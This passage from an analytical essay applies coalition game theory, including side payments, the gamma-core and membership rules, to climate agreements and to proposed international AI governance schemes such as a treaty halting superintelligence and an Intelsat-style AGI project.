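How much each member must receive to stay depends on what the others would do if it left. The members then need a way to provide that much to each of them. Most of the theory assumes that parties can pay one another without loss, and economists who test it on climate models usually assume the same. Their calculations show how much depends on these payments.

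### Who would pay whom in a climate agreement

*Simulating with RICE Coalitionally Stable Burden Sharing Agreements for the Climate Change* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 1999) uses a model of the world economy and climate by William Nordhaus and Zili Yang. Each region in the model decides how much to invest and how far to cut its emissions, and warming reduces output in every region. For every possible coalition, Eyckmans and Tulkens compared what its members would get under full cooperation with what they would get by leaving, under the gamma assumption.

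Without payments, the efficient plan placed too great a burden on the former Soviet Union, China and, to a lesser extent, the United States. When Eyckmans and Tulkens added payments, using a version of Chander and Tulkens's sharing rule adapted to pollution that builds up over time, no coalition could gain by leaving. The existing proof did not guarantee this, because it requires damage to rise in proportion to the stock of pollution, whereas in the model damage rises faster. The result also held in their 2003 version, *Simulating coalitionally stable burden sharing agreements for the climate change problem*, which introduced a modified model called CWS.

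*Efficiency vs. stability of climate coalitions* (Bréchet, Gérard and Tulkens, 2010) updated the CWS model and applied both schools' tests to all 63 coalitions that the model's six regions can form. The table shows what each region gains from full cooperation compared with no agreement, in billions of 1990 dollars, discounted over the three centuries to 2300.

| Region | Gain without payments | Payment received or made | Gain after payment |
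|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 680 | −312 | 368 |
| European Union | 473 | −209 | 264 |
| Japan | 110 | −42 | 68 |
| Former Soviet Union | 44 | −23 | 21 |
| China | −92 | +196 | 104 |
| Rest of the world | −219 | +389 | 170 |

China and the rest of the world can cut emissions cheaply, so the efficient plan assigns them a large share of the cuts, and they lose from it unless they are compensated. The payments come to about 586 billion dollars, more than half of the 996 billion total gain from cooperation. That gain is only a quarter of one percent of the regions' combined payoff.

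With payments, none of the 63 coalitions could do better by leaving. Without them, 18 could, and each of the 18 includes China or the rest of the world. The figure of 18 may be too high, because Bréchet and colleagues ruled out payments among the six regions but added up the payoffs within each departing coalition, as if its members could still pay one another. If nobody can make payments, a coalition leaves only if each member gains, so some of the 18 might stay. But China and the rest of the world would each leave alone, so the plan without payments fails under either assumption.

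Forecasts also affect who has to pay. The United States was one of the regions that needed compensation in 1999, but in the updated model it pays more than any other region. A treaty that fixed payments based on one forecast could pay the wrong members.

Another difficulty is that the gains come late. Eyckmans and Tulkens found that cooperation costs more than it yields until 2100. Countries cannot borrow against benefits that far away, so they would have to spread the payments out over time.

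### When the others are expected to carry on

Payments are less able to hold a coalition together if a member that leaves expects the others to stay. The coalition must then give each member at least what it could get by free-riding, and its total payoff may be too small to do so. Bréchet and colleagues call a coalition potentially internally stable if its total is enough. In their model, all pairs and trios meet this condition, as do ten of the fifteen groups of four and one of the six groups of five, but the coalition of all six does not. Without payments, the United States and the European Union form the only coalition that is both internally and externally stable.

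The five-member group that passes excludes the European Union. The EU suffers heavy damage in this model and would demand deep emissions cuts that are expensive for its partners, so the other five are easier to hold together without it.

In *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions*, Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues (2015) ran the same kind of test on five models, but did not test the gamma-core. In the table, "stable" means internally stable. The last two columns give the largest share of the possible gain that any stable coalition achieves.

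| Model | Regions | Largest stable coalition, no payments | Largest stable coalition, with payments | Share of gain, no payments | Share of gain, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICA | 11 | 4 | 6 | 24% | 47% |
| STACO | 12 | 2 | 9 | 7% | 68% |
| CWS | 6 | 2 | 6 | 77% | 100% |
| WITCH (seven coalitions tested) | 13 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 38% |
| RICE | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6% | 11% |

Payments raise the achievable gain in every model, but only in CWS can a coalition of all countries be stable. *The incentives to participate in and the stability of international climate coalitions*, an OECD paper that also uses WITCH, similarly finds that with suitable payments every country could gain from a worldwide coalition, but that neither that coalition nor any smaller one that would matter for the climate appears stable.

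The good result for CWS deserves some suspicion. Bréchet and colleagues could not stabilise all six regions in their version of the model, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In the later version, damage rises with the cube of warming instead of the square, but Bréchet and colleagues also tried that change, and the best coalition they could stabilise was still the group of five. CWS also treats the rest of the world, which had 61% of the world's people in 2000, as a single party. A coalition of two can achieve 77% of the possible gain only because the rest of the world is one of the two. In reality, the rest of the world is more than a hundred governments, each of which could free-ride on the others.

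Payments also have to go to the right parties. Lessmann and colleagues tested several formulas that governments and campaigners have proposed as fair or practical. Allocating emission permits equally per person cut the number of internally stable coalitions from 54 to 4 in MICA, from 23 to 9 in STACO, and to zero in the other three models. In every model, a formula based on historical responsibility moved at least six times as much money as stability required. In three of the five models, the payments that do stabilise coalitions tend to come from the regions that suffer most from warming, as they do under Chander and Tulkens's rule.

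### Coalitions that cannot make payments

All of these authors measure a coalition by its total payoff, as do the usual definitions of the core. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) sets out the alpha, beta, gamma and delta versions, and in each a coalition's worth is the sum of its members' payoffs.

The total gain is of little use if the parties share something they cannot sell to one another. Influence over what an AI tries to achieve may be an example, because a government might not accept any amount of money to let the system act against the government's principles.

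Without payments, each coalition S in each partition P has a set V(S, P) of attainable payoff lists. A list contains one payoff for each member. It belongs to the set if the members can reach those payoffs through their own actions, given how the other coalitions in P respond. A list x for all the parties is in the gamma-core if the grand coalition can attain it and no coalition S has a list y in V(S, {S} ∪ [N∖S]) with

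yᵢ > xᵢ for every member i of S.

Without payments between members, a coalition leaves only if every member gains. If members can pay each other, it is enough for their total payoff to rise, because the winners can compensate the losers.

Ruling out payments weakens the grand coalition, but it also weakens groups that might leave it. In the three-party game, where a unit of effort is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the three parties, parties 1 and 2 get a total of 18 if they act as a pair and 15.5 if they act separately. To reach 18, each must make an effort of 3. Party 1 would then get only 4.5, less than the 5.5 it gets alone, so without payments it would refuse to join the pair.

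### Dividing the work instead of the money

The grand coalition has the same problem with party 1, which gets nothing from equal efforts of 6 without payments and 5.5 by leaving. The others can keep it in by letting it do less. To see which divisions of the work make sense, give the parties' payoffs weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and choose the efforts that maximise the weighted sum. A unit of effort by any party adds w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ to this sum. At effort qᵢ, another unit costs party i an amount qᵢ, which counts wᵢ times. Party i should therefore stop at

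qᵢ = (w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃) / wᵢ.

A party with more weight does less work. With weights of 7, 3.5 and 3, the bracket is 23 and the efforts are 3.29, 6.57 and 7.67. The table compares this division with some others.

| Arrangement | Efforts | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1, 2, 3 | 5.5, 10, 13.5 | 29 |
| Equal efforts, no payments | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 18, 36 | 54 |
| Party 1 gets just enough to stay | 4.89, 6.29, 6.29 | 5.5, 15.2, 32.6 | 53.3 |
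| Gains in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3 | 4, 5.83, 7.35 | 9.2, 17.4, 24.5 | 51.1 |
| Weights of 7, 3.5 and 3 | 3.29, 6.57, 7.67 | 12.1, 13.5, 23.2 | 48.8 |
| Equal efforts with the sharing rule's payments | 6, 6, 6 | 9.7, 18.3, 26 | 54 |

If parties 1, 2 and 3 receive 12.1, 13.5 and 23.2 respectively, no coalition can do better by leaving, provided the others then separate. Each party gets more than it would alone. Parties 1 and 2 receive 25.6 between them and would get 18 if they left as a pair. Parties 1 and 3 receive 35.3 and would get 24, while parties 2 and 3 receive 36.6 and would get 30. The pairs would therefore stay even if their members could pay each other.

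The parties can divide the burden unequally instead of using payments, but the total then falls from 54 to 48.8, a loss of about a fifth of the gain from cooperation. The total falls because party 3 does work that party 1 could do at lower cost. Party 3's last unit of effort costs it 7.67, while party 1 could supply another unit for 3.29. With payments, party 1 would do that extra work and party 3 would pay for it.

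The loss depends on how much the others want to give party 1, and is only 0.7 if they give it just enough to stay in the agreement. The parties can still share gains in proportion to marginal damages, as the sharing rule does, by making efforts of 4, 5.83 and 7.35. Each then gets 88% of the gain it would have had with payments. So in this game, the loss from being unable to make payments is fairly small, as long as the parties expect an agreement to collapse when someone leaves.

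Being unable to make payments matters more if a party that leaves expects the others to keep cooperating. Party 2 gets 13.5 under the last division without payments, but would get at least 16.9 by leaving if parties 1 and 3 stayed together. With payments, a division such as 11, 18.5 and 24.5 would still keep everyone in. Without them, the parties can reach payoffs of about 10.5, 17 and 22.4, and whether these are enough depends on how the two remaining parties would share their work. A coalition that can make payments has one best plan, whoever ends up with the money, but one that can't has many, which produce different amounts of effort. Party 2, for example, could get anything from 16.9 to 17.5 by leaving. If each party expects the most it could get by leaving, no division without payments satisfies all three.

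This adds uncertainty for a party considering leaving, because it has to predict what bargain each group will strike as well as who will group with whom. When several outcomes are possible, Chander selects the one with the highest total for the coalition, but members who cannot share that total have no reason to agree on that outcome.

### Which results survive

Results about identical parties that share the work equally still hold without payments. In the four-party game, equal efforts give each party 8 without payments. Barrett's limit of three and the groupings that Ray and Vohra derive for equal sharing do not depend on payments either. The delta-core of the four-party game is empty with or without payments.

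Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 that a form of the balancedness test also works without payments. The game used here passes that test for any number of parties and any constant marginal benefits. Chander and Tulkens's theorem does not apply as stated without payments, because their rule consists of payments. Helm's more general proof does not apply directly either, because it compares totals.

In the three-party case, suppose that each pair, acting without the third, could reach certain payoffs for its two members. Neither member of a pair makes less effort than it would alone, because if it did, raising its effort to that level would benefit both. Now suppose that all three cooperate, and each makes the average of its efforts in its two pairs.

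1. Its cost is no higher than its average cost in the two pairs, because the cost rises faster than the effort.
2. It benefits from at least as much total effort. When it was in a pair, the outsider made only the effort it would make alone, and in the new plan the outsider does at least that much.

So the three together can reach any list that every pair can reach. The same reasoning works for any balanced set of coalitions, so by Scarf's theorem the gamma-core contains at least one list.

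The argument requires marginal benefits to be constant. If marginal damage rises with pollution, a stable list may still exist, but the argument does not prove it. In 1971 Scarf proved a broader result under mild conditions on payoffs, but he used Aumann's alpha assumption that outsiders do whatever harms the coalition most.

Computer scientists have begun to study the core for software agents that have goals instead of money. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023), each agent has a goal written as a logical formula, which a run of the system either satisfies or does not. The agents can make binding agreements. In the paper's first version of the core, a coalition leaves only if it can secure a benefit whatever the others do, much as under the alpha assumption. Gutierrez and colleagues find this too cautious, because the coalition must allow for responses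 that the others would never rationally choose. Their second version counts only responses that leave the remaining agents no worse off than before.

That restriction helps little in a game about a shared danger. If party 1 cuts its effort to 1, parties 2 and 3 can get at most 30 together, down from 36.6. No response leaves them both as well off as before, so party 1 cannot use the test to predict how they will respond.

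### Substitutes for money in an AI agreement

What follows is inference from these models, since the climate results say nothing directly about AI.

Payments would still be useful in an AI agreement, because members of an Intelsat-style project could use its returns to compensate one another for costs and lost profits. They might be able to do this early, whereas the climate surplus arrives after 2100. Payments work less well with a party that objects to what the system will do.

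Influence over the AI's objectives can sometimes replace payments. Suppose a jointly controlled AI assigned the work in the three-party game to maximize a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. Party 1 would leave if the weights were equal but stay if they were 7, 3.5 and 3. The parties would bargain over weights instead of payments, and their total payoff would fall as they moved away from equal weights.

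This works only if the system can trade off the parties' interests by degrees. If a government insists that the AI must never help with a certain kind of weapon, a slightly larger weight doesn't benefit it unless the increase is enough to bring the ban into effect. Its payoff is then closer to the all-or-nothing goals that Gutierrez and colleagues study. The parties would also have to check that the system follows the weights they agreed on, which is far harder than checking that a bank transfer was made.

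Votes are easier to count than weights, but they are a poor way to transfer gains between members. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 of 100 votes, and a decision needs 51. The first member can win with either of the others, and the other two cannot win without it. The member with 1 vote therefore has as much power as the member with 49. Moving 24 votes from the second member to the third would not change any member's power, but moving a single vote to the first member would let it decide everything alone. Members therefore cannot use votes like these to make small adjustments. A majority may also later undo concessions it made to win a vote. Requiring unanimity on some questions would prevent that, but each member could then hold out for more.

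Computing power comes closer to money, because the members can divide it finely and most of them want it. But it can also help a member leave. Suppose the plan with equal efforts leaves party 1 with 0, and the others give it chips worth 6. If party 1 can keep the chips when it leaves, it gets 6 by staying and 11.5 by leaving, so it still leaves. If it would lose them, it gets only 5.5 by leaving, so it stays. Hosting the chips and granting computing time month by month would therefore work better than shipping the hardware, though a member that already distrusts the host may not regard that as much of a payment.

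Members can share gains through access to the finished system, which the others can withdraw and which need not take much away from them. But access keeps a member in the coalition only if the member cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere, and a party that thinks the system pursues the wrong aims gains little from access.

The members can also make concessions on other issues, such as trade or security. Finus (2004) treats such linkage as an alternative to monetary transfers in environmental treaties. It works best when the parties have different priorities. Suppose two members must settle two questions about an AI, and each question can go only one member's way. If one member values the first question at 5 and the second at 1, and the other the reverse, each can concede the question it cares less about and get 5. If both have the same priorities, splitting the questions gives one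 member 5 and the other 1, and no exchange between these two issues can make up the difference. Control over shutting the system down could easily be a question that every member puts first. They would then have to add a benefit from outside the AI agreement, and a member that left would have to lose that benefit too.

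## Whether joint control of an AI helps or harms outsiders

In the four-party game, everyone outside a coalition gains when it grows, because its members' extra effort makes everybody safer. A joint AI project could instead harm outsiders. If several governments build a system that gives them a military or economic advantage, the countries left out may be worse off, and the harm may grow with each government that joins. Outsiders then want to join, but members may prefer to keep them out.

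### Three parties in a contest

Suppose three countries compete for an advantage over one another. If they act separately, each gets a payoff of 2. If two of them combine, they get 7 between them, or 3.5 each, and the third gets 0. The merger has a negative externality because it lowers the outsider's payoff from 2 to 0.

Suppose also that all three together get 9, or 3 each. Nobody would leave alone, because a lone leaver gets at most 2. But any two could leave together and get 3.5 each. To prevent this, each of the three pairs must receive at least 7. These minimums add up to 21, which counts every party twice, so the three parties together need at least 10.5. Only 9 is available, so the core is empty.

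A party shut out by the other two could offer them 4 each to let it in, keeping 1 of the 9 for itself. But once inside, it could propose a new pair to one of them, with 4.5 for the partner and 2.5 for itself, leaving the other with nothing. Whatever the agreement, some pair can upset it in this way.

If all three together get 14, an equal split gives each about 4.67. Any two then receive about 9.33 between them and would get only 7 by leaving, so they stay. The core contains many such divisions. Full cooperation is stable in this example if it produces at least 10.5, one and a half times what a pair can get.

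In the four-party game, a single party could break up the grand coalition by leaving. Under joint control of an AI, a party that leaves alone gets little or nothing, and the danger is instead that a majority will exclude someone.

### The gamma assumption in reverse

Suppose the three parties together get 14 and one considers leaving. Under the gamma assumption the other two separate, so the leaver expects 2, but it gets 0 if they stay together. The assumption therefore makes a leaver optimistic here, the opposite of its effect in the pollution case.

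A party that is optimistic about leaving needs a larger share to stay, so fewer divisions are stable. A division of 7, 7 and 0 is in the delta-core but not in the gamma-core, where each party gets at least 2. The gamma assumption rules out about a quarter of the divisions in the delta-core. It had the opposite effect in the four-party game, where the gamma-core contained the equal division and the delta-core was empty. Chander proves that, in general, every division in the gamma-core is also in the delta-core when externalities are negative, and every division in the delta-core is also in the gamma-core when they are positive.

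In one of Chander's examples, whether any division is stable depends on the assumption. Three parties get 15 together. If all three act separately, two get 2 each and the third gets 9. Any two that team up get 9 between them, and the one left out gets 1. The third party resembles a country with a clear lead in AI, which does well as long as its rivals are divided. Under the gamma assumption, the other two split up if the leader leaves, so it demands 9. The other two also demand 9 as a pair, which brings the total to 18, more than the 15 available, so the core is empty. Under the delta assumption, the other two stay together and the leader would get only 1 by leaving, so an equal division is stable.

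The leader's demand for 9 isn't very convincing. Its two rivals get 9 if they stay together and only 4 if they separate, so they have little reason to help it by splitting up.

Here, as Chander points out, a cautious leaver would guess that the remaining parties stay together, so Chander and Tulkens's defence of the gamma assumption as a cautious guess fails.

The remaining parties' response is also easier to predict. When one party leaves the three-party coalition, which gets 14, the other two get 7 by staying together and 4 by separating. Staying together is better for them and worse for the leaver, so they can deter a lone leaver without hurting themselves, whereas in the pollution game deterring a leaver hurt them, at least for a time.

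### Who decides who may join

Under open membership, a party can join any coalition without its members' consent, while under exclusive membership the members can refuse. In the contest with a total of 9, the outsider joins the pair if membership is open. This raises its payoff from 0 to 3 and lowers each existing member's from 3.5 to 3, and none of the three then gains by leaving on its own. If membership is exclusive, the pair refuses the outsider to avoid that loss.

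The economist Sang-Seung Yi examined membership rules in *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997). Customs unions and many research alliances harm outsiders (a negative externality). For identical parties and payoffs typical of such groups, Yi found that under open membership, outsiders keep joining until everyone is in one coalition. When members can refuse newcomers, they often stop admitting them before everyone is in. When externalities are positive, open membership rarely brings everyone in, because parties prefer to benefit without joining. Eyckmans and Finus see the same pattern across the literature, with small stable coalitions when externalities are positive and large ones when they are negative.

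The result for negative externalities depends on the parties being alike. The economist Paul Belleflamme studied firms that form associations to cut their costs before they compete. Earlier models with identical firms had predicted a single association. Belleflamme allows at most two associations and shows that firms that differ can split between them, with each association made up of the firms that value it most. Countries that want different things from an AI could similarly end up in two rival projects, even if both were open to everyone.

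The right to refuse newcomers can help cooperation when externalities are positive. Suppose three parties in the four-party game have formed a trio and the fourth is alone. A member that leaves the trio to stand alone gets 5.5, the same as it got in the trio. If it can join the fourth party without permission, the result is two pairs and it gets 6. The fourth party would fall from 9.5 to 6, so it would refuse if it could. Exclusive membership therefore preserves the trio, with a total payoff of 26, while open membership leads to two pairs and a total of 24.

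Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, compare six sets of rules and find that agreements are easier to sustain when membership is exclusive and when forming a coalition requires more consensus. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* similarly finds that when much of firms' research leaks to other firms, exclusive membership leads to larger groups and more investment than open membership, although a coalition of all the firms is rare under either rule.

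Letting outsiders join an AI project therefore matters most when the project harms them, which is also when its founders have the most reason to exclude them.

### What the outsiders would face otherwise

Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 11*, calls externalities positive only if no merger harms any outsider, and negative only if no merger helps one. An AI agreement that helps one outsider and harms another meets neither definition, so we have to assess its effect on each outsider separately.

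Both definitions compare a merger with the same parties acting apart. Suppose two governments are racing to build powerful AI and decide to combine their projects. The combined project may leave everyone else worse off than if nobody had built the AI. But if the merger makes an accident less likely, outsiders may still be better off than if the race had continued. Anyone who claims that joint control helps or harms outsiders therefore needs to specify what would happen without it.

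### An agreement to halt dangerous AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for near-leading models in 2025. Its members would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, possibly for decades.

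If superintelligence would kill everyone, as the draft's preamble states, a halt protects both members and outsiders. Outsiders would benefit without contributing to the coalition's budget or admitting its inspectors. They could also keep renting monitored chips in member countries, although Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could ban this.

Outsiders would face other disadvantages. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. The draft also authorises "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, that is developing superintelligence or about to do so. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. A single member could act on evidence it considers credible, and the coalition's governing council would review the action. Only members can use the treaty's dispute procedure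 to complain about misuse of these powers, so an outsider targeted by mistake would have to seek redress elsewhere.

Whether an outsider gains overall depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Scher and colleagues write that many people put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. Suppose an outside country values its survival at 100 and loses 4 because the treaty stops it from buying chips. If it believes the treaty removes a 10% risk of extinction, it expects to gain 10, which leaves it better off by 6. If it thinks the treaty removes only a 1% risk, it expects to be worse off by 3. Governments can therefore disagree about whether the same treaty has a positive or negative externality.

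The chip ban is also meant to make countries join, since members may own and make AI chips under supervision. In the four-party game, any penalty above 1.5 gives an outsider a reason to join the other three. A penalty above 6 would leave it with less than the 3.5 it gets when there is no agreement. A penalty between 1.5 and 6 can therefore discourage free riding and still leave the outsider better off than it would be without a treaty.

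Free riding is also a narrower problem here than in a climate treaty. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few could train a leading AI system soon. A country that doesn't plan to train one already does most of what the treaty would require. The coalition mainly needs to worry about countries that could build dangerous systems, host developers who build them, or supply those developers with chips.

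The Netherlands and Taiwan have leverage they could threaten to use, because the Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines and Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "significant power or specific leverage" over AI may join the governing council. But at first only the United States and China would sit on it, and either could veto a decision. The council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members, who could only recommend changes and request inspections. A small country would therefore gain little control by joining the treaty.

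A threat to build superintelligence would probably not win a country better terms. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance and argues that it has to defeat superintelligence projects, because some actors want superintelligence too much to be deterred. Members would see themselves as acting in self-defence, so they would have a stronger motive than countries asked to punish a free-rider on emissions, although striking a well-armed country would still be dangerous.

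A member that withdrew from the treaty would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Under these terms it would not return to the position it held before the treaty, and if the other members could enforce them, leaving would be worth far less than in the usual models of treaties.

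### A project to build AI for its members

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the nine-founder project modelled on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), calling it "Intelsat for AGI". The project would eventually build superintelligence. He tentatively considers such a project desirable but warns that many of the details are probably wrong.

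The plan divides ownership as follows:

| Owners | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies get none. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Decisions about the alignment target (the basic aims and rules that developers train the AI to follow) would need a two-thirds majority, as would decisions to deploy or release a model.

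The nine founders have 67% between them, just over two thirds, so other countries could not block a decision on which the founders agreed, even if they bought every remaining share and could vote with all of them. If companies bought most of the 23%, the United States might not need the other founders. It would have two thirds of the votes by itself once 22% of the equity carried no vote, unless the rules counted those shares in the total. The summary of the plan includes a second condition to prevent this. Two thirds of the founding members must also agree, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight founders to change the AI's aims. The draft treaty text omits this condition, so under that text, whether the United States could change the aims alone would depend on who bought the shares.

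The project could help outsiders by replacing a race to build AGI. MacAskill hopes that a monopoly on AGI would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments, and he proposes a rule against making the AI loyal to any single country or person. But outsiders would have no vote on the AI's aims, and the project could leave its members far more powerful than everyone else.

A country outside the project stays in good standing if it attacks no member and can show that it has trained no model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. That limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. In return, the country gets some of the profits, paid access to certain models and trade in AI products, along with promises that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty and that it will get a fair share of newly valuable resources. Half of the equity reserved for countries in good standing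 is divided equally among them and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own less than 0.1% of the project. That might still be worth a great deal if AGI made the project very profitable.

Countries that lose their good standing would lose all these benefits and be unable to trade in AI. The project's members decide by the same two-thirds majority who is in good standing, so an outsider's benefits depend on a vote in which it has little or no say.

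Several countries have enough leverage to demand more than this. MacAskill says they could try to bring the United States into a joint project by threatening to withhold chips or chip-making machines, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival system. More extreme threats include cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. The list of founding members includes countries from the chip supply chain because they have this kind of leverage. MacAskill adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States.

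MacAskill also suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. In the three-party contest, a party that stays alone gets 2 if the other two are divided and 0 if they have combined. By uniting first, the other democracies could therefore make it less attractive for the United States to proceed alone.

The original Intelsat offers some evidence about empty threats. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European governments in the 1960s considered threatening to build their own satellite system, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions required another 12.5%, so it needed some European support. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

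The plan for AGI also starts with an interim treaty, which would last until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. But outsiders might be in a weaker position by then, because a project that already controlled superintelligence might never face a serious rival, whereas competing satellite systems appeared as the technology spread.

### Those who can threaten nothing

Most countries produce no essential part of an AI chip and could not build a competing system. The core does not protect them, because it guarantees a party only what it could get by leaving, alone or with others.

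One of Chander's examples shows how little a party can receive in the gamma-core. Four identical parties produce 192 together, and one division in the core gives three of them 64 each and the fourth nothing. The other three would produce only 54 without the fourth, but it gets nothing if all four separate, so it has no claim of its own under the gamma assumption. Another division in the same core gives it 138 and the other three 18 each. The core allows both divisions and gives no reason to call either one fair.

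Outsiders who contribute nothing to a project are in a worse position. Suppose a group of builders can get 14 from an AI project by building the system in the way that suits them best. A bystander would then have 1, compared with 5 if nobody built it. A safer design would leave the builders with 13 and the bystander with 4, raising the total from 15 to 17.

The builders can get 14 without the bystander's agreement, so any division in the core gives them at least 14 and leaves the bystander with at most 3. The bystander has to pay them at least 1 to get the safer design. If it cannot pay, they choose the design that leaves it with 1. Even if it pays, it ends up with less than the 5 it had before.

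The bystander could claim 5 under the gamma assumption, but only because the assumption has the remaining players separate no matter who leaves. The bystander's refusal would then make the builders separate and abandon the project. But the builders lose nothing when the bystander refuses, so they have no reason to separate.

One principle of fairness would be that a project must leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. To follow it in this example, the builders would adopt the safer design and pay the bystander 1, keeping 12. If they would otherwise get 6 between them, as the three parties in the contest do when they act separately, this would still double their payoff. But they could get 14 by ignoring the principle, so they would need some reason other than their own interests to follow it, such as a moral commitment or pressure from their own citizens.

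The answer also depends on what would happen without the joint project. MacAskill admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to prevent one country from deciding everything. Outsiders may well gain from the project if the alternative is an AGI built by the United States alone, because the project offers them equity and some promises. But if the alternative is that nobody builds AGI yet, as MIRI wants, the project exposes them to risks they never agreed to take.

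MacAskill's plan offers the powerless more than the core requires, because every country in good standing receives equity, even those that could not harm the project. But the stated reasons for sharing benefits are mostly strategic, since sharing should discourage theft, espionage and racing. MacAskill adds briefly that sharing is fairer and will improve people's lives. A country that could not steal or race has to rely on these last two reasons.

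Intelsat's history suggests that such generosity can fade. The United States wanted to serve developing countries partly to win them over during the Cold War, so even countries with little power had something to offer. After the Cold War that motive weakened, rich countries stopped supporting the old arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

If the halt in MIRI's agreement prevents extinction, even weak countries benefit, because the coalition can't withhold that benefit from anyone. A country would still need bargaining power to influence how long the halt lasts, which uses of AI remain legal and who may own the chips.

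## Whether a broken AI agreement can be answered in time

The gamma assumption deters a party from leaving only if the others can respond while their response still matters. In climate policy they have plenty of time. In the four-party game, a party that secretly cuts its effort from 4 to 1 gains 4.5 a year until the others notice and separate, then loses 4.5 a year. If each year's payoff counts 5% less than the last, the threat of separation still deters the party even if the others take 13 years to respond.

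This works because the party can't keep what it gains in those 13 years once the response comes, but a party that breaks an AI agreement might gain an advantage that it keeps even after the response.

| | Climate agreement | Agreement to limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Builds up over decades | Possibly months |
| Visibility of a breach | Fuel statistics and satellites reveal most emissions | A party can hide a training run in an ordinary-looking building |
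| Reversibility | The leaver can resume its cuts, though past emissions keep warming the planet | Others can copy a finished model, and a loss of control may be permanent |
| Decisive parties | Dozens of governments | The United States, China and a few chip suppliers |
| The leaver's prize | Lower costs for as long as the others carry on | Possibly a lasting lead over everyone else |

An AI agreement would probably have fewer parties than a climate agreement, which makes a breach easier to answer. When one of 100 parties leaves a climate agreement, the others would have to give up almost everything to punish it. If one of two AI powers breaks an agreement, the other has an obvious reason to react. The other differences between AI and climate agreements mostly make a response harder. Countries left the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement openly, but a government that wanted to win an AI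 race would hide its breach for as long as it could.

### A prize that may last

The argument for breaking the agreement is that a country with much stronger AI could use it to improve its AI further, or to gain military power that its rivals could not match. Its rivals' response would then come too late to take away any of its gains. The argument against is that a race may end with nobody in control of the AI, which would harm the country that started the race along with the rest.

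Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put both arguments into one formula. Let cooperation be worth 1 to each of two parties, and winning a race be worth U. If a race ends in disaster with probability d, and otherwise the party that broke the agreement wins with probability p, breaking it is worth

U × (1 − d) × p.

With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, this exceeds 1 only if p is above 74%. Two evenly matched parties would each win about half the time if they noticed a breach at once, and slow detection raises p by giving the first mover a head start. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, a 56% chance is enough to make a breach worthwhile. If d is above 1 − 1/U, no head start is worth having. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U, which does not follow from their formula.)

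They assume that losing the race is no better than a disaster, and admit that this is unrealistic, since most states would rather be dominated by people than destroyed by machines. If losing were worth half as much as cooperating, the 74% would fall to 61%.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

In Aarne and Petrie's formula, the risk of disaster is a fixed number. In practice, it depends on how far AI is ahead of the knowledge needed to control it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include this dependence in their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh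 think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

A firm that develops at full speed raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, where α is greater than β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, a strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β), but without risk.

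An income that grows at a steady rate is worth its current level divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. A constant risk of disaster λ has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If the discount rate is r and the firms start level on the threshold, then per unit of current profit

pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing is worth 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger, which means

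λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose α is 0.5 a year, β is 0.3, r is 0.25 and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Pacing is then worth 6.7 times the current annual profit. Racing would be worth 20 times that profit if it were safe, but only 4 times if λ is 0.2. A λ of 0.2 means about an 18% chance of disaster each year. Racing and pacing are worth the same when λ is 0.1.

Even when both firms would be better off pacing, each may still race. The risk depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses ground and stays in just as much danger.

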